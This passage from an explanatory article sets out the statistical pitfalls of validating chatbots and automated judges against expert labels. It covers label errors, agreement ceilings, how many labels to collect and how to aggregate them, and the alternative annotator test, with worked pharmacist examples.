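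The condition can fail badly. In another experiment from the label-error paper, a model learned to tag parts of speech in tweets from the majority votes of crowd workers, which differed from the labels of 17 experts on about 20% of the words. On held-out tweets, the model matched the crowd's labels 89.3% of the time but the experts' labels only 82.0%. If the crowd's error rate was the same on these tweets as on the rest, the model must have repeated at least 48% of the crowd's mistakes. If its mistakes had been independent of the crowd's, it could not have matched the crowd's labels more than 69% of the time.

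Holding out the test queries doesn't prevent this. The tagger had never seen the test tweets, but it had learned the crowd's habits from other tweets. A chatbot trained on one group of pharmacists' preferences could do the same if those pharmacists, or others with similar training, label the test queries.

The researchers also tried to repair the labels automatically by correcting those that differed most from a group of models' predictions. This worked for the film reviews, where measured and true accuracy both came out at 95.1%. It worked poorly for the tweets, because the method misses mistakes that the models have learned. Their measured accuracy fell only from 89.3% to 88.5%, while the true accuracy stayed at 82.0%.

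### Is human agreement an upper bound?

Researchers often claim that a system can't match people better than people match each other. This is false in general. Suppose 80% of pharmacists would accept a certain response. Two randomly chosen pharmacists agree about it if both accept or both reject:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A judge that always gives the majority's answer matches a randomly chosen pharmacist 80% of the time. It agrees with pharmacists more often than they agree with each other, because either pharmacist in a pair may hold a minority opinion and the judge never does.

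In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of the claim that a machine's performance cannot exceed the agreement between annotators. They found six papers that stated the claim explicitly, but none cited a source, and a professional literature search service found none either. They did find six papers describing a total of 20 language-processing systems that had exceeded the agreement between annotators.

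Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, confirmed with simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated two annotators who labelled items somewhat randomly and trained a simple model on labels from both. The model's average F1 with the annotators was 0.67, compared with 0.58 between the annotators. The gap grew when one annotator was stricter than the other, because the model learned a compromise between them.

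A model could agree with the annotators less than they agree with each other if they used information it didn't have, especially if its own answers were also partly random. This can realistically happen when a judge model sees only the conversation but the pharmacists also know their local prescribing rules. Human agreement is a useful comparison, and Boguslav and Cohen found that systems tend to score higher on tasks where people agree more. But a developer who stops improving a system once it matches human agreement may be stopping too early.

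Xu and colleagues show that the rate at which annotators agree sets an upper limit on their average accuracy. If each annotator is more likely to be right when another one is, that limit is roughly the square root of their pairwise agreement. Physicians who agree 78% of the time, as in HealthBench, could then be right at most about 88% of the time on average, assuming that each case has a correct answer.

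### Comparing a judge with a panel's consensus

Many papers compare how well experts match each other with how well a model matches the experts' combined label. These numbers measure different things. Combining labels removes some of the individual experts' noise, so the model gets an easier target.

In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), which covers the quality of scientific figures, an AI agent's ratings were within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while two human raters were within one point of each other only 71.5% of the time. The paper rightly warns against interpreting this as superhuman performance. *What Users Cannot See* gives a similar warning. Its automated judges had a kappa of at least 0.63 with the experts' average on every quality, including endorsement, on which the two experts had a kappa of only 0.40 with each other.

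*RouterWorld* (2026) is less careful. Six experts and an automated judge labelled 150 answers. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority was 0.84, the same as Fleiss' kappa among the experts, and the paper concludes that the judge has "human-level reliability". But pairs of experts agreed on 95% of the labels, while the judge matched the majority on 92%. At that level of pairwise agreement, one expert should give the same label as most experts 95% to 97% of the time. The judge seems slightly worse than a typical expert, although the difference is only a few labels out of 150.

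A fair comparison scores the human and the model against the same labels, as the alternative annotator test does.

### The 71.4% ceiling for research reports

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to compare 5,651 pairs of long, AI-written research reports. Both reports in a pair answered the same query. Three experts from a pool of 16 independently chose the better report in each pair, and the majority choice became the reference label.

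Lv and colleagues then trained a model to write a rubric for each query. Another model used the rubric to score both reports, and the result counted as correct if the experts' preferred report scored higher. This happened for 65.68% of the held-out pairs. The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, which Lv and colleagues call a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that their model has closed most of the gap and that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

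The model's 65.68% is its agreement with the majority of three experts, so the 71.4% agreement between one expert and another is not its ceiling. The real ceiling is the score of an ideal model that always picks the report most experts would prefer. If experts vote independently on any given pair, that score depends on how their disagreement is spread over the pairs.

At one extreme, some pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips. Experts always agree on the certain pairs and agree half the time on the others. If $c$ is the share of certain pairs,

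$$c + \frac{1-c}{2} = 0.714, \qquad c = 0.428$$

The ideal model gets every certain pair right and half of the coin flips:

$$0.428 + 0.572 \times 0.5 = 0.714$$

At the other extreme, all pairs are equally contested. For each pair, a share $p$ of experts prefer the more popular report, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.714, \qquad p \approx 0.827$$

The ideal model is right whenever at least two of the three experts choose the more popular report:

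$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.92$$

Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a ceiling in between, so the ceiling is at least 71.4% and at most about 92%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model's 65.68% is between 37% and 73% of the way from guessing to the best possible score. The model's score has a sampling error of about four points either way, since the test set contains only a tenth of the pairs.

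Neither extreme is likely to be exactly true, and three votes per pair aren't enough to tell which is closer. Lv and colleagues report that 57.8% of the pairs had unanimous labels, but this adds almost no information beyond the pairwise agreement. A fourth vote would help, because about 21% of the pairs should split two against two if some pairs are certain and the rest are coin flips, compared with 12% if all pairs are equally contested.

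Borgohain and Mariathas similarly claim that physician disagreement in HealthBench "sets a structural ceiling on performance". The physicians' 78% agreement is again the lowest that ceiling could be. By the same reasoning, an ideal judge could match a randomly chosen physician up to 87% of the time.

### Correlations with unreliable ratings

When experts give ratings on a scale, researchers often report the correlation between their ratings and a model's. Noise in the ratings lowers this correlation, an effect called attenuation:

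$$r_{\text{obs}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

$R_x$ and $R_y$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of ratings, and $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation without noise. The noise in one set must be unrelated to the noise in the other.

In Jafari and colleagues' study, the reliability of the three psychiatrists' averaged ratings ranged from 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the quality being rated. Even a perfectly consistent model that captured everything the psychiatrists had in common would correlate with their average at only $\sqrt{0.22} \approx 0.47$ to $\sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75$. An observed correlation of 0.40 would be poor on the most reliable quality and close to the maximum on the least reliable one.

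Dividing the score by the square root of the reliability corrects for attenuation, but any error in the reliability estimate carries over to the result, which can exceed 1 when there are few raters. Shared bias is a bigger danger. If the experts and the model both prefer long answers, that preference counts as true agreement, and the correction makes that agreement look larger.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates the ceiling differently, using the average correlation between one person's ratings and everyone's combined ratings. The paper attributes cases where a model exceeds this value to estimation error, but a good model can exceed it simply because it lacks the individual person's noise. Suppose three people rate each item and a single rating has a reliability of 0.50. One person's ratings will correlate at about 0.82 with the average of all three, while a model that gave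 the true values would reach 0.87.

### Leaving out contested items

Developers can avoid doubtful labels by dropping the items on which experts disagree. This usually raises the score. In HealthBench, physicians agreed on 77.5% of the cases. If a system is right on 90% of those and 60% of the rest, its overall accuracy is

$$0.775 \times 0.90 + 0.225 \times 0.60 \approx 0.83$$

Filtering out cases on which experts disagree can raise the agreement score without any change to the system. Linzmayer and colleagues excluded about a third of their triage cases. If a system matched the expert answer on 90% of the remaining cases and 60% of the excluded ones, filtering out that third would raise its score from 80% to 90%.

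Removing contested cases can also reverse a ranking. A rival system that is right on 88% of the agreed cases and 75% of the contested ones has the better overall score, at 85%, but the lower score on the agreed cases alone, at 88% against 90%. A hospital might well prefer the rival, because contested cases often lack information about the patient and the hospital's patients will also leave things out.

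It is reasonable to filter out contested items, because the majority label may depend on which experts were available, and sometimes there is no correct answer to score against. When calculating corrected accuracy, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) leaves out items whose true label remains ambiguous, because it is unclear what would count as being right on them.

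But filtering out disagreements doesn't remove all the doubtful items, especially when only two experts label each one. Suppose HealthBench consisted only of cases where physicians always agree and cases where each physician picks one of two labels at random. A 77.5% agreement rate would then mean that 45% of the cases were labeled at random. Two physicians would agree on half of those by luck, so they would still make up 29% of the filtered set. This is the extreme case, but it shows why two matching labels are weak evidence that an item is clear.

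### Scoring agreed and contested items separately

Instead of dropping the contested items, developers can report a separate score for them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, did this for several datasets, including one in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. They compared the majority label with that of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model:

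| Items | Share of items | Alpha among people | Alpha, model and majority | Model matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

Overall, the model seems to agree with people as well as they agree with each other, but in the separate scores it looks better than people on the contested items and worse on the clear ones. It got 11% of the unanimous items "wrong", which is hard to attribute to ambiguity. Elangovan and colleagues found the same pattern in expert ratings of summaries.

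The model's apparent advantage on contested items means little, because when two people give opposite labels to a yes/no item, their agreement is zero, but any third label must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues showed this with a program that labelled at random. It appeared to do better than the simulated people when many items were contested, and its poor performance became obvious only as the share of agreed items rose.

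However, the comparison on unanimous items is unfair to the model. The people's alpha of 1.00 is guaranteed because Elangovan and colleagues selected these items for unanimity. A sixth person would sometimes disagree, and the table lets us estimate how often. Any four of the five people were unanimous on about $0.58 + 0.25/5 = 63\%$ of items, and all five were unanimous on 58%, so the fifth person agreed with the other four in $58/63 \approx 92\%$ of those cases. A sixth person should agree with five unanimous people at least that often, so the model's real shortfall on these items is between 3 and 11 points.

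Separate scores would also help with the research reports. If the model's errors come mainly from ambiguous pairs, it should do very well on the unanimous pairs. An ideal model would get at least 87% of them right, even if every pair were either certain or a coin flip.

Finding the items experts disagree on requires several expert labels per item, but disagreement among models can flag likely ones more cheaply. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that agreement between subject-matter experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with each other. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, three experts and three models labelled 4,052 items. The experts disagreed on 60% of the items where the models were not unanimous.

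The experts' and models' majority labels matched on 90.42% of all items, and on 98.67% of the 2,867 items where both groups were unanimous. This implies that they matched on only about 70% of the other 1,185 items, where at least one group was divided. A developer who keeps every item on which the models are unanimous can't expect 98.67% agreement, because the experts were divided on 569 of those 3,436 items.

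## How should expert judgments be collected and combined?

Before a company can score its chatbot, it has to decide which experts to hire, how many should label each response, what to show them, which answers to allow, and how to turn those answers into a reference label. Each choice can change the score even if the chatbot stays the same.

### Who should label?

The choice of experts determines whose judgment the score represents. Three pharmacists from a company's own head office, however skilled, are a poor sample for supporting a claim that pharmacists endorse its chatbot. Skill also matters, and in *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) suggest matching items to annotators with the relevant expertise, so that each label is more likely to be right than wrong.

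It is better to assign responses at random among pharmacists who are equally qualified for a topic. If one pharmacist labels every response about drug interactions and another labels every response about storage, nobody can tell whether the chatbot is worse at interactions or the first pharmacist is stricter.

### One label or several?

Most AI benchmarks use between one and five raters per item, according to the technology news site DIGIT. More raters make each reference label more trustworthy but leave less money for additional items.

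Suppose the company can afford 600 labels and wants to know which of two automated judges is better. It could collect one label for each of 600 responses, or three labels for each of 200 responses and take the majority vote. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, single labels give the best chance of picking the better of two systems that sort items into two categories.

A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. If each label is right with probability $q$, mistakes in the labels shrink the expected gap between the two judges' scores by a factor of $2q-1$. A majority of three independent labels is right with probability $3q^2-2q^3$, so voting makes the expected gap larger by

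$$\frac{2(3q^2-2q^3)-1}{2q-1} = 1 + 2q(1-q)$$

This is never more than 1.5. Labelling three times as many responses instead reduces the random error in the gap by a factor of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$, which is a larger gain. The full proof is much longer and applies only to large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt searched more than four billion combinations of values numerically and found no exception.

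For example, suppose the two judges are right on 85% and 80% of responses, each pharmacist is right on 90%, and all their mistakes are independent. The better judge then scores higher about 96% of the time with 600 single labels, but only about 88% of the time with 200 majority votes. Asking two pharmacists, and a third only if they disagree, gives the same majority votes as always asking three. It uses about 2.2 labels per response, so 600 labels cover 275 responses, but the better judge would still score higher only about 92% of the time.

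Dorner and Hardt list some exceptions. Several labels per item may be worth paying for if new items are expensive to obtain, or if the company wants to know a judge's exact accuracy and not just which judge is better. With single labels, a judge that is right 90% of the time would score 82%. With the majority of three labels, it would score 88%, which is closer to its true accuracy.

Collecting one label per response can also rank the worse judge higher if that judge shares the experts' mistakes. Suppose the better judge alone is right on 15% of responses, and the worse judge alone is right on another 10%. If the labels are right 75% of the time on the first group and 95% on the second, the worse judge will score 1.5 points higher on average, and labeling more responses this way will only make the company more confident in the wrong ranking. Taking the majority of three labels per response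 would put the better judge ahead by about half a point, but only if the pharmacists' mistakes are independent. If most pharmacists are wrong about a response, adding more of them makes the wrong label more likely.

Both judges should label the same responses, whichever number the company chooses. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that items vary in difficulty, so two systems scored on different items are hard to compare.

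The advice changes when the goal is to learn how opinion divides on each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest number of labels that would allow reliable comparisons while accounting for human disagreement. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough for at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten labels per item. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained models on sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. About ten annotators per pair were enough for a model to learn roughly how opinion was split, but it took 20 to 50 to learn which pairs people disagree about most.

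Such designs can leave very few items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), on two datasets, some measures could detect a difference with 1,000 labels in total, but only if each item had 40 to 100 labels. That leaves 10 to 25 items, too few to cover the questions patients ask about their medicines.

A moderate number of labels per item may be a reasonable compromise. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examined how well a few labels predict the rest of a panel's votes, using three datasets about emotions. The first extra label on an item improved the predictions about three times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed number of labels across items worked better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. However, experts judging medical advice may behave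 differently from people labelling emotions.

| What the company wants to know | Labels per response |
|---|---|
| Which of two judges is better | One |
| How accurate a judge is | Several, at least on a random sample |
| How much the experts agree | Two or more, at least on a random sample |
| How expert opinion divides on each response | Ten or more |

### What 12,980 single labels can't reveal

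*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* describes a retail chatbot evaluation in which four trained annotators labelled 12,980 records to check an automated judge. Each record went to only one annotator, so the labels can't be used to measure how often the annotators agreed with each other.

No two annotators labelled the same record, so percent agreement, kappa and alpha cannot be calculated for them. It is also impossible to estimate how often the labels are wrong, to report separate scores for clear and contested records, or to test whether the judge agrees with the annotators as well as they agree with each other. When the judge and the label differ, either the judge or the annotator could be wrong. The paper acknowledges most of this and describes its scores as agreement with the available labels, not with an adjudicated human consensus.

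The labels are still useful for comparing judges. The five models tested as judges had macro F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.93, and 12,980 records are better for ranking them than a third as many records with three labels each would probably have been. (Dorner and Hardt's proof doesn't strictly apply, because it covers only two categories and one of the retail tasks had 156.)

A small overlap between annotators can be enough to measure their agreement. Collecting a second label on a random 5% of the records would have added 649 labels. If the annotators agreed about 90% of the time, that sample would have been enough to estimate their agreement rate to within about two percentage points.

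### What should the experts see?

Pharmacists need to know what information the chatbot had. If they see the patient's age and medicines but the chatbot received only the question, they may reject a response for ignoring facts it never had. If they see too little about the patient, each may imagine a different one, which probably explains some of the disagreement in HealthBench. They should also label responses without seeing each other's labels or the chatbot's name. When they answer the questions themselves, they shouldn't see the chatbot's draft first, because seeing a draft pulls experts towards the model's answer.

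Experts also need a rubric, but a good one is hard to write before reading any responses. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) had nine practitioners use a tool for building automated judges. The practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading the outputs changed their minds about the criteria. The paper calls this criteria drift.

A pharmacist might start with a rubric that requires a response to be accurate and mention serious risks. After 30 responses, she notices that many tell patients to "ask your doctor" without saying whether to call today or wait for the next appointment. She decides to count this as a fault and rejects the next such response. Her first 30 labels now follow a different rule from the rest, and a measure of her consistency would score the change the same way as carelessness.

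It is better to revise the rubric on practice responses, freeze it, and only then label the test set. Forbidding her to change her mind would also keep the labels consistent, but it would preserve a rubric she knows to be worse. Dorner and Hardt similarly advise collecting several labels for a small sample first, then adjusting the instructions and the choice of annotators. Reese and colleagues did something similar with their criteria for replies to people with psychosis. If a serious problem turns up after labelling has begun, the pharmacists should relabel the earlier responses under the new rubric.

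The practice responses should come from several chatbots. A rubric based on one chatbot's faults may have nothing on the faults of its successor.

### What may the experts answer?

Most studies use *forced choice*, in which an annotator must pick exactly one label. With a *response set*, the annotator selects every label that could reasonably apply. The difference matters when an expert considers two labels reasonable, which may happen if the rubric is vague or the question lacks context. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies how forced choice affects the selection of automated judges.

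In their model, an observed label is the result of three things:

$$\mathbf{o} = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

Here $\theta^*$ gives the share of annotators who would hold each possible response set after careful thought. $E$ describes how mistakes, such as overlooking a missing warning, change those response sets. $F$ describes how annotators choose one label when they consider several reasonable. The result, $\mathbf{o}$, is the share of annotators who pick each label.

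Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner. The chatbot replies "Ask your doctor first" but doesn't mention bleeding, and the rubric has no rule on whether a response must explain the risk. Suppose also that half of all pharmacists think both "acceptable" and "not acceptable" are reasonable labels, and that four in five of that half pick "not acceptable" to be safe when forced to choose.

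Suppose two automated judges each rate this response many times. Judge A has the same response sets as the pharmacists, but when both labels seem reasonable, it picks "acceptable" four times out of five. Judge B never considers both labels reasonable.

| | Only "acceptable" is reasonable | Both are | Only "not acceptable" is | Picks "acceptable" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 20% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
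| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| Judge B | 30% | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Judge B looks perfect and Judge A looks wrong under forced choice, but response sets reverse the order. Seventy percent of pharmacists include "acceptable" among the labels they find reasonable. Judge A includes it in 70% of its runs, and Judge B in only 30%. If the company allows any response that at least half of pharmacists consider acceptable, Judge A will correctly allow this one and Judge B will block it.

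Mistakes complicate this further. Suppose one in ten of the pharmacists who would consider both labels reasonable overlooks the missing warning and sees only "acceptable" as reasonable. The share who pick "acceptable" rises from 30% to 34%. Of those 34 points, 20 come from pharmacists who consider only that label reasonable, 5 come from the oversight, and 9 come from pharmacists who consider both reasonable and had to pick one. Researchers who see only the 34% can't recover this breakdown. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without mistakes, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only if every response set has its own answer option.

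People and models may resolve ambiguity differently for many reasons. A pharmacist responsible for patients' safety has reason to reject a doubtful response, while a model's choice may reflect its training or the wording of its instructions. Guerdan and colleagues didn't test these explanations in their preprint, but they found large differences between models. They estimated how often a judge that had picked the negative label would also have considered the positive one reasonable. For the fluency of summaries, this ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges.

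In a test of 9 commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, validation with forced choices sometimes selected a judge that performed as much as 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. Performance was measured by how well a judge did a practical job, such as deciding which outputs to block.

The 31% loss is the worst case, and it depends on the assumption that people resemble the models. The datasets contained only forced choices from the human raters, so the researchers had to simulate the raters' response sets, using values in the range they had estimated for the models. A study that collected both forced choices and response sets from real experts would be more convincing. The finding that judges resolve ambiguity differently doesn't depend on this simulation, because the models answered in both formats.

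The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "both labels are reasonable", with instructions on when to use it. A company that already has thousands of forced choices could collect both kinds of answer on a small sample. In the preprint's experiments, 100 paired ratings worked almost as well as response sets for everything. However, selecting every reasonable label may take experts longer.

When only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the full split of human labels with the judge's, using a measure called KL divergence:

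$$D = \sum_k h_k \log\frac{h_k}{j_k}$$

where $h_k$ and $j_k$ are the shares of human and judge labels that are $k$. This heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives a label that many people chose. It wouldn't rescue Judge A, though, since Judge B matches the pharmacists' forced choices exactly and gets a perfect score of 0.

### How to turn several labels into one

Suppose five pharmacists label the "Ask your doctor first" response, and three accept it while two reject it.

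Under **majority vote**, the reference label is "acceptable". This works well if there is a correct label, each pharmacist is more likely than not to find it, and their mistakes are independent. Three pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time will then produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. But a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label, and Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* criticises this loss of information.

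If the pharmacists hold different standards, the majority label mostly reflects whom the company hired. Two of them may think every response about bleeding risk must explain the danger, while the others think a referral is enough. Replacing one lenient pharmacist with a strict one would change the label, though nobody has made a mistake.

Voting can also give contradictory results when a rubric has several criteria. Suppose a response must be both safe and clear. One pharmacist finds it safe but unclear, another finds it clear but unsafe, and a third finds it both. Two consider it safe and two consider it clear, so it passes if the pharmacists vote on each criterion. But two would reject it, so it fails if they vote on the overall verdict. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, because it can also happen when several judges decide a case. The company has to choose one procedure before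 it sees the labels.

In **adjudication**, the experts discuss their disagreement or a senior expert settles it. This is useful when someone has overlooked a fact. Krause and colleagues (2018) had retinal specialists discuss photographs of diabetic patients' eyes that they had graded differently. When the adjudicated grade differed from the majority vote, the most common reason was that the majority had missed a tiny lesion.

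Discussion works less well when the experts know the same facts and still disagree. The most senior or most stubborn person may win, and the final label will look like a consensus. A company should therefore calculate agreement from the labels the experts gave before the discussion.

**The Dawid-Skene model**, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates how reliable each expert is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. It doesn't need an answer key. For "acceptable" and "not acceptable" labels, it works as follows:

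1. For each response, start with the share of pharmacists who rejected it as a first estimate of the probability that it is bad.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common bad responses are, how often each pharmacist rejects a bad response, and how often each rejects a good one.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each response is bad.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

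The third step uses Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{labels}) = \frac{\rho \prod_j P(x_j \mid \text{bad})}{\rho \prod_j P(x_j \mid \text{bad}) + (1-\rho)\prod_j P(x_j \mid \text{good})}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of bad responses and $x_j$ is pharmacist $j$'s label. Say 10% of responses are bad. One pharmacist rejects 90% of the bad responses and 2% of the good ones, while two others each reject 50% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. If the first pharmacist rejects a response and the other two accept it, the formula gives a 58% probability that it is bad, so the model overrules the majority.

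The model assumes that each response has one true label and that, given that label, the pharmacists' mistakes are independent. When most of them share a bias, the model treats their agreement as accuracy and underrates anyone who correctly disagrees. It also needs enough labels from different pharmacists on the same responses. With two pharmacists, there are five unknown rates but only three independent numbers in the data, so many different sets of rates fit equally well.

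Different standards are a serious problem for this model because it can only treat them as errors. It would probably give very little weight to the low boundaries scores from Expert C, the strictest psychiatrist on that quality in Jafari and colleagues' study. The resulting labels would look cleaner, but they would barely reflect Expert C's considered professional standard.

**Keeping the full distribution** means recording that 60% of the pharmacists accepted the response. A system can then earn credit for matching the division of opinion, and the company can treat a 60% response differently from a unanimous one. Both uses assume that the panel is a fair sample of the profession and large enough to estimate the share. With five pharmacists, the 95% Wilson interval around 60% runs from 23% to 88%. The distribution also doesn't show why the other 40% disagreed, which may have been due to carelessness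 or a stricter standard.

Reporting a separate score for each school of experts can preserve the differences between them. If the chatbot's approval rate is 90% among pharmacists who consider a referral sufficient and 60% among those who require an explanation, an average of 75% describes neither group. The 60% score is the relevant one for a hospital that requires explanations.

Reporting a separate score for each school of experts only works if the schools exist independently of the ratings. If a company sorts pharmacists into strict and lenient groups after seeing their ratings, it will find two groups even when the differences are random. It should ask the pharmacists about their standards beforehand and recruit several from each school. Separate scores are also unsuitable for factual disputes. If one group believes that ibuprofen doesn't increase bleeding, the company should check the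 evidence instead of publishing a score for each belief.

To find out which kind of disagreement it has, the company could show each pharmacist the other side's reasons and ask for a second label. A pharmacist who overlooked a fact will probably change the label, while one with a different standard probably won't. The test is imperfect because people also give in to pressure or defend their mistakes. But it requires only a few dozen contested responses and can help the company choose between a single reference label and separate scores.

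The company should keep every individual label whichever method it uses. As Dorner and Hardt point out, if a dataset contains only the majority labels, nobody can later study the disagreement or combine the labels in another way.

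## When can an automated judge stand in for the experts?

Three pharmacists can label a few hundred responses, but a company that keeps updating its chatbot may want to check thousands every month. An automated judge makes that affordable. Before relying on one, the company needs to know how often it agrees with the pharmacists, whether another pharmacist would agree with them more often, and how its mistakes affect the chatbot's score.

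### How often do judges match experts?

In an early comparison, GPT-4 agreed with experts less often than the experts agreed with each other. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compare pairs of chatbot responses to 25 prompts from their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. It agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%, rising to 68% and 64% when it was told to act as an expert in the field. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and the psychologists 72%.

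These percentages are imprecise. All four of the judge's figures are multiples of 4%, which fits 25 comparisons, so the expert persona probably changed the result on only one prompt in each field. The Wilson interval for 17 matches out of 25 (68%) runs from 48% to 83%, which includes both the 50% expected by chance and the dietitians' own 75%.

The written explanations are more useful. The experts objected to misleading diet advice and to a response that guessed at a diagnosis from vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems and praised responses for following the prompt. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas the experts preferred answers a patient could easily follow. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its match rates are a poor guide to current judges, but these mistakes are still worth checking for.

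More recent judges sometimes agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. In the triage benchmark by Linzmayer and colleagues, GPT-4.1 agreed with each of two human annotators more often than they agreed with each other. That comparison excludes replies that a human marked "unclear"; one annotator used that label once and the other used it 15 times. If every "unclear" counts as a disagreement, the judge agrees with each human on 74.2% of the 132 replies, and the humans agree with each other on 64.4%. Neither comparison is quite fair, because the judge had no "unclear" option.

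Two of the paper's authors were the annotators, and their professions aren't given in the validation. They labelled the urgency each reply conveyed rather than the urgency the patient needed, and Linzmayer and colleagues note that the check doesn't cover clinical correctness. A judge doesn't need medical training to recognise that "call an ambulance now" is urgent advice. This suggests dividing the work so that physicians decide how urgent each case is and the judge only labels how urgent the chatbot's advice was.

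### The alternative annotator test

A match rate of 80% may be excellent on a hard task and poor on an easy one. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed, compares the judge with what the company could have instead, which is another expert. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 items that they have all labelled. It works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert, say pharmacist A. For each response, calculate the share of the remaining pharmacists whom the judge matches, and the share whom A matches.
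2. Calculate how often the judge does at least as well as A, $\rho^f$, and how often A does at least as well as the judge, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract a cost allowance, $\varepsilon$, from A's rate, because a pharmacist's labels cost much more than a judge's. The judge wins over A if $\rho^f$ is significantly greater than $\rho^h - \varepsilon$.
4. Repeat this for every expert, and correct the results for the number of tests, because some tests will succeed by luck.
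5. The judge passes if it wins over at least half of the experts.

Step 3 uses a paired t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \bar d = \rho^h - \rho^f$$

Here $n$ is the number of responses and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between A and the judge on each response. A large negative $t$ favours the judge. For expert annotators, Calderon and colleagues recommend an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2.

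For example, three pharmacists and an automated judge label 100 responses as acceptable or not. The pharmacists are unanimous on 75 responses, and the judge's label differs from theirs on 18 of those. On the other 25, one pharmacist dissents from the other two. Pharmacist A dissents 13 times, B 3 times and C 9 times, and the judge's label matches the majority in 12, 2 and 8 of these cases, respectively.

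Now leave out A. Whenever B and C disagree with each other, any label matches exactly one of them, so A and the judge tie. A therefore does better than the judge only on the 18 responses where the judge contradicts all three pharmacists. The judge does better than A only on the 12 where A was the odd one out and the judge sided with B and C. The same reasoning gives the other rows:

| Pharmacist left out | Judge does better | Pharmacist does better | Tie | $t$ | p-value |
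|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 18 | 70 | −2.56 | 0.006 |
| B | 2 | 18 | 80 | −0.95 | 0.17 |
| C | 8 | 18 | 74 | −1.99 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, the judge would win over A and C, because both p-values are below 0.05, and it would pass. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction, which compares the smallest p-value with a stricter limit, here

$$\frac{0.05}{3 \times (1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13)} \approx 0.009$$

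The limits for the second smallest and largest p-values are two and three times that, or 0.018 and 0.027. Only the p-value for A is below its limit. The judge wins against only one of the three pharmacists, so it fails the test.

The judge can "win" in this test even when it does worse than the expert. Pharmacist A did better than the judge on 18 responses and worse on 12, yet the judge wins over A because it is significantly less than 20 points behind. A 20-point allowance makes sense if expert labels are expensive and mistakes do little harm. For drug advice, the company might choose a smaller allowance, or require the judge to win over more than half of the pharmacists, which Calderon and colleagues suggest for high-stakes fields.

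The 20-point allowance can also let through a useless judge. If no more than 10 of the 100 responses are bad, a judge that accepts everything can contradict a unanimous panel at most 10 times, so it passes. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for lopsided labels like these. The company should use it, or at least check separately how many bad responses the judge catches.

### What if the experts disagree?

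The alternative annotator test is easier for a judge to pass when the experts disagree more. In the example with three pharmacists, a pharmacist can do better than the judge only on responses where the panel is unanimous, and there are fewer of those when the pharmacists disagree more.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that all three pharmacists and the judge label by flipping coins. On 100 responses, the pharmacists will be unanimous on about 25, and the judge will contradict them on about half of those. The judge will also do better than each pharmacist on about 12 or 13 responses, so the average difference is close to zero. With an allowance of 0.2, $t$ is about −4 for each pharmacist, and the judge will usually win against all three. The program that labelled at random in Elangovan and colleagues' study benefited from contested items in the same way.

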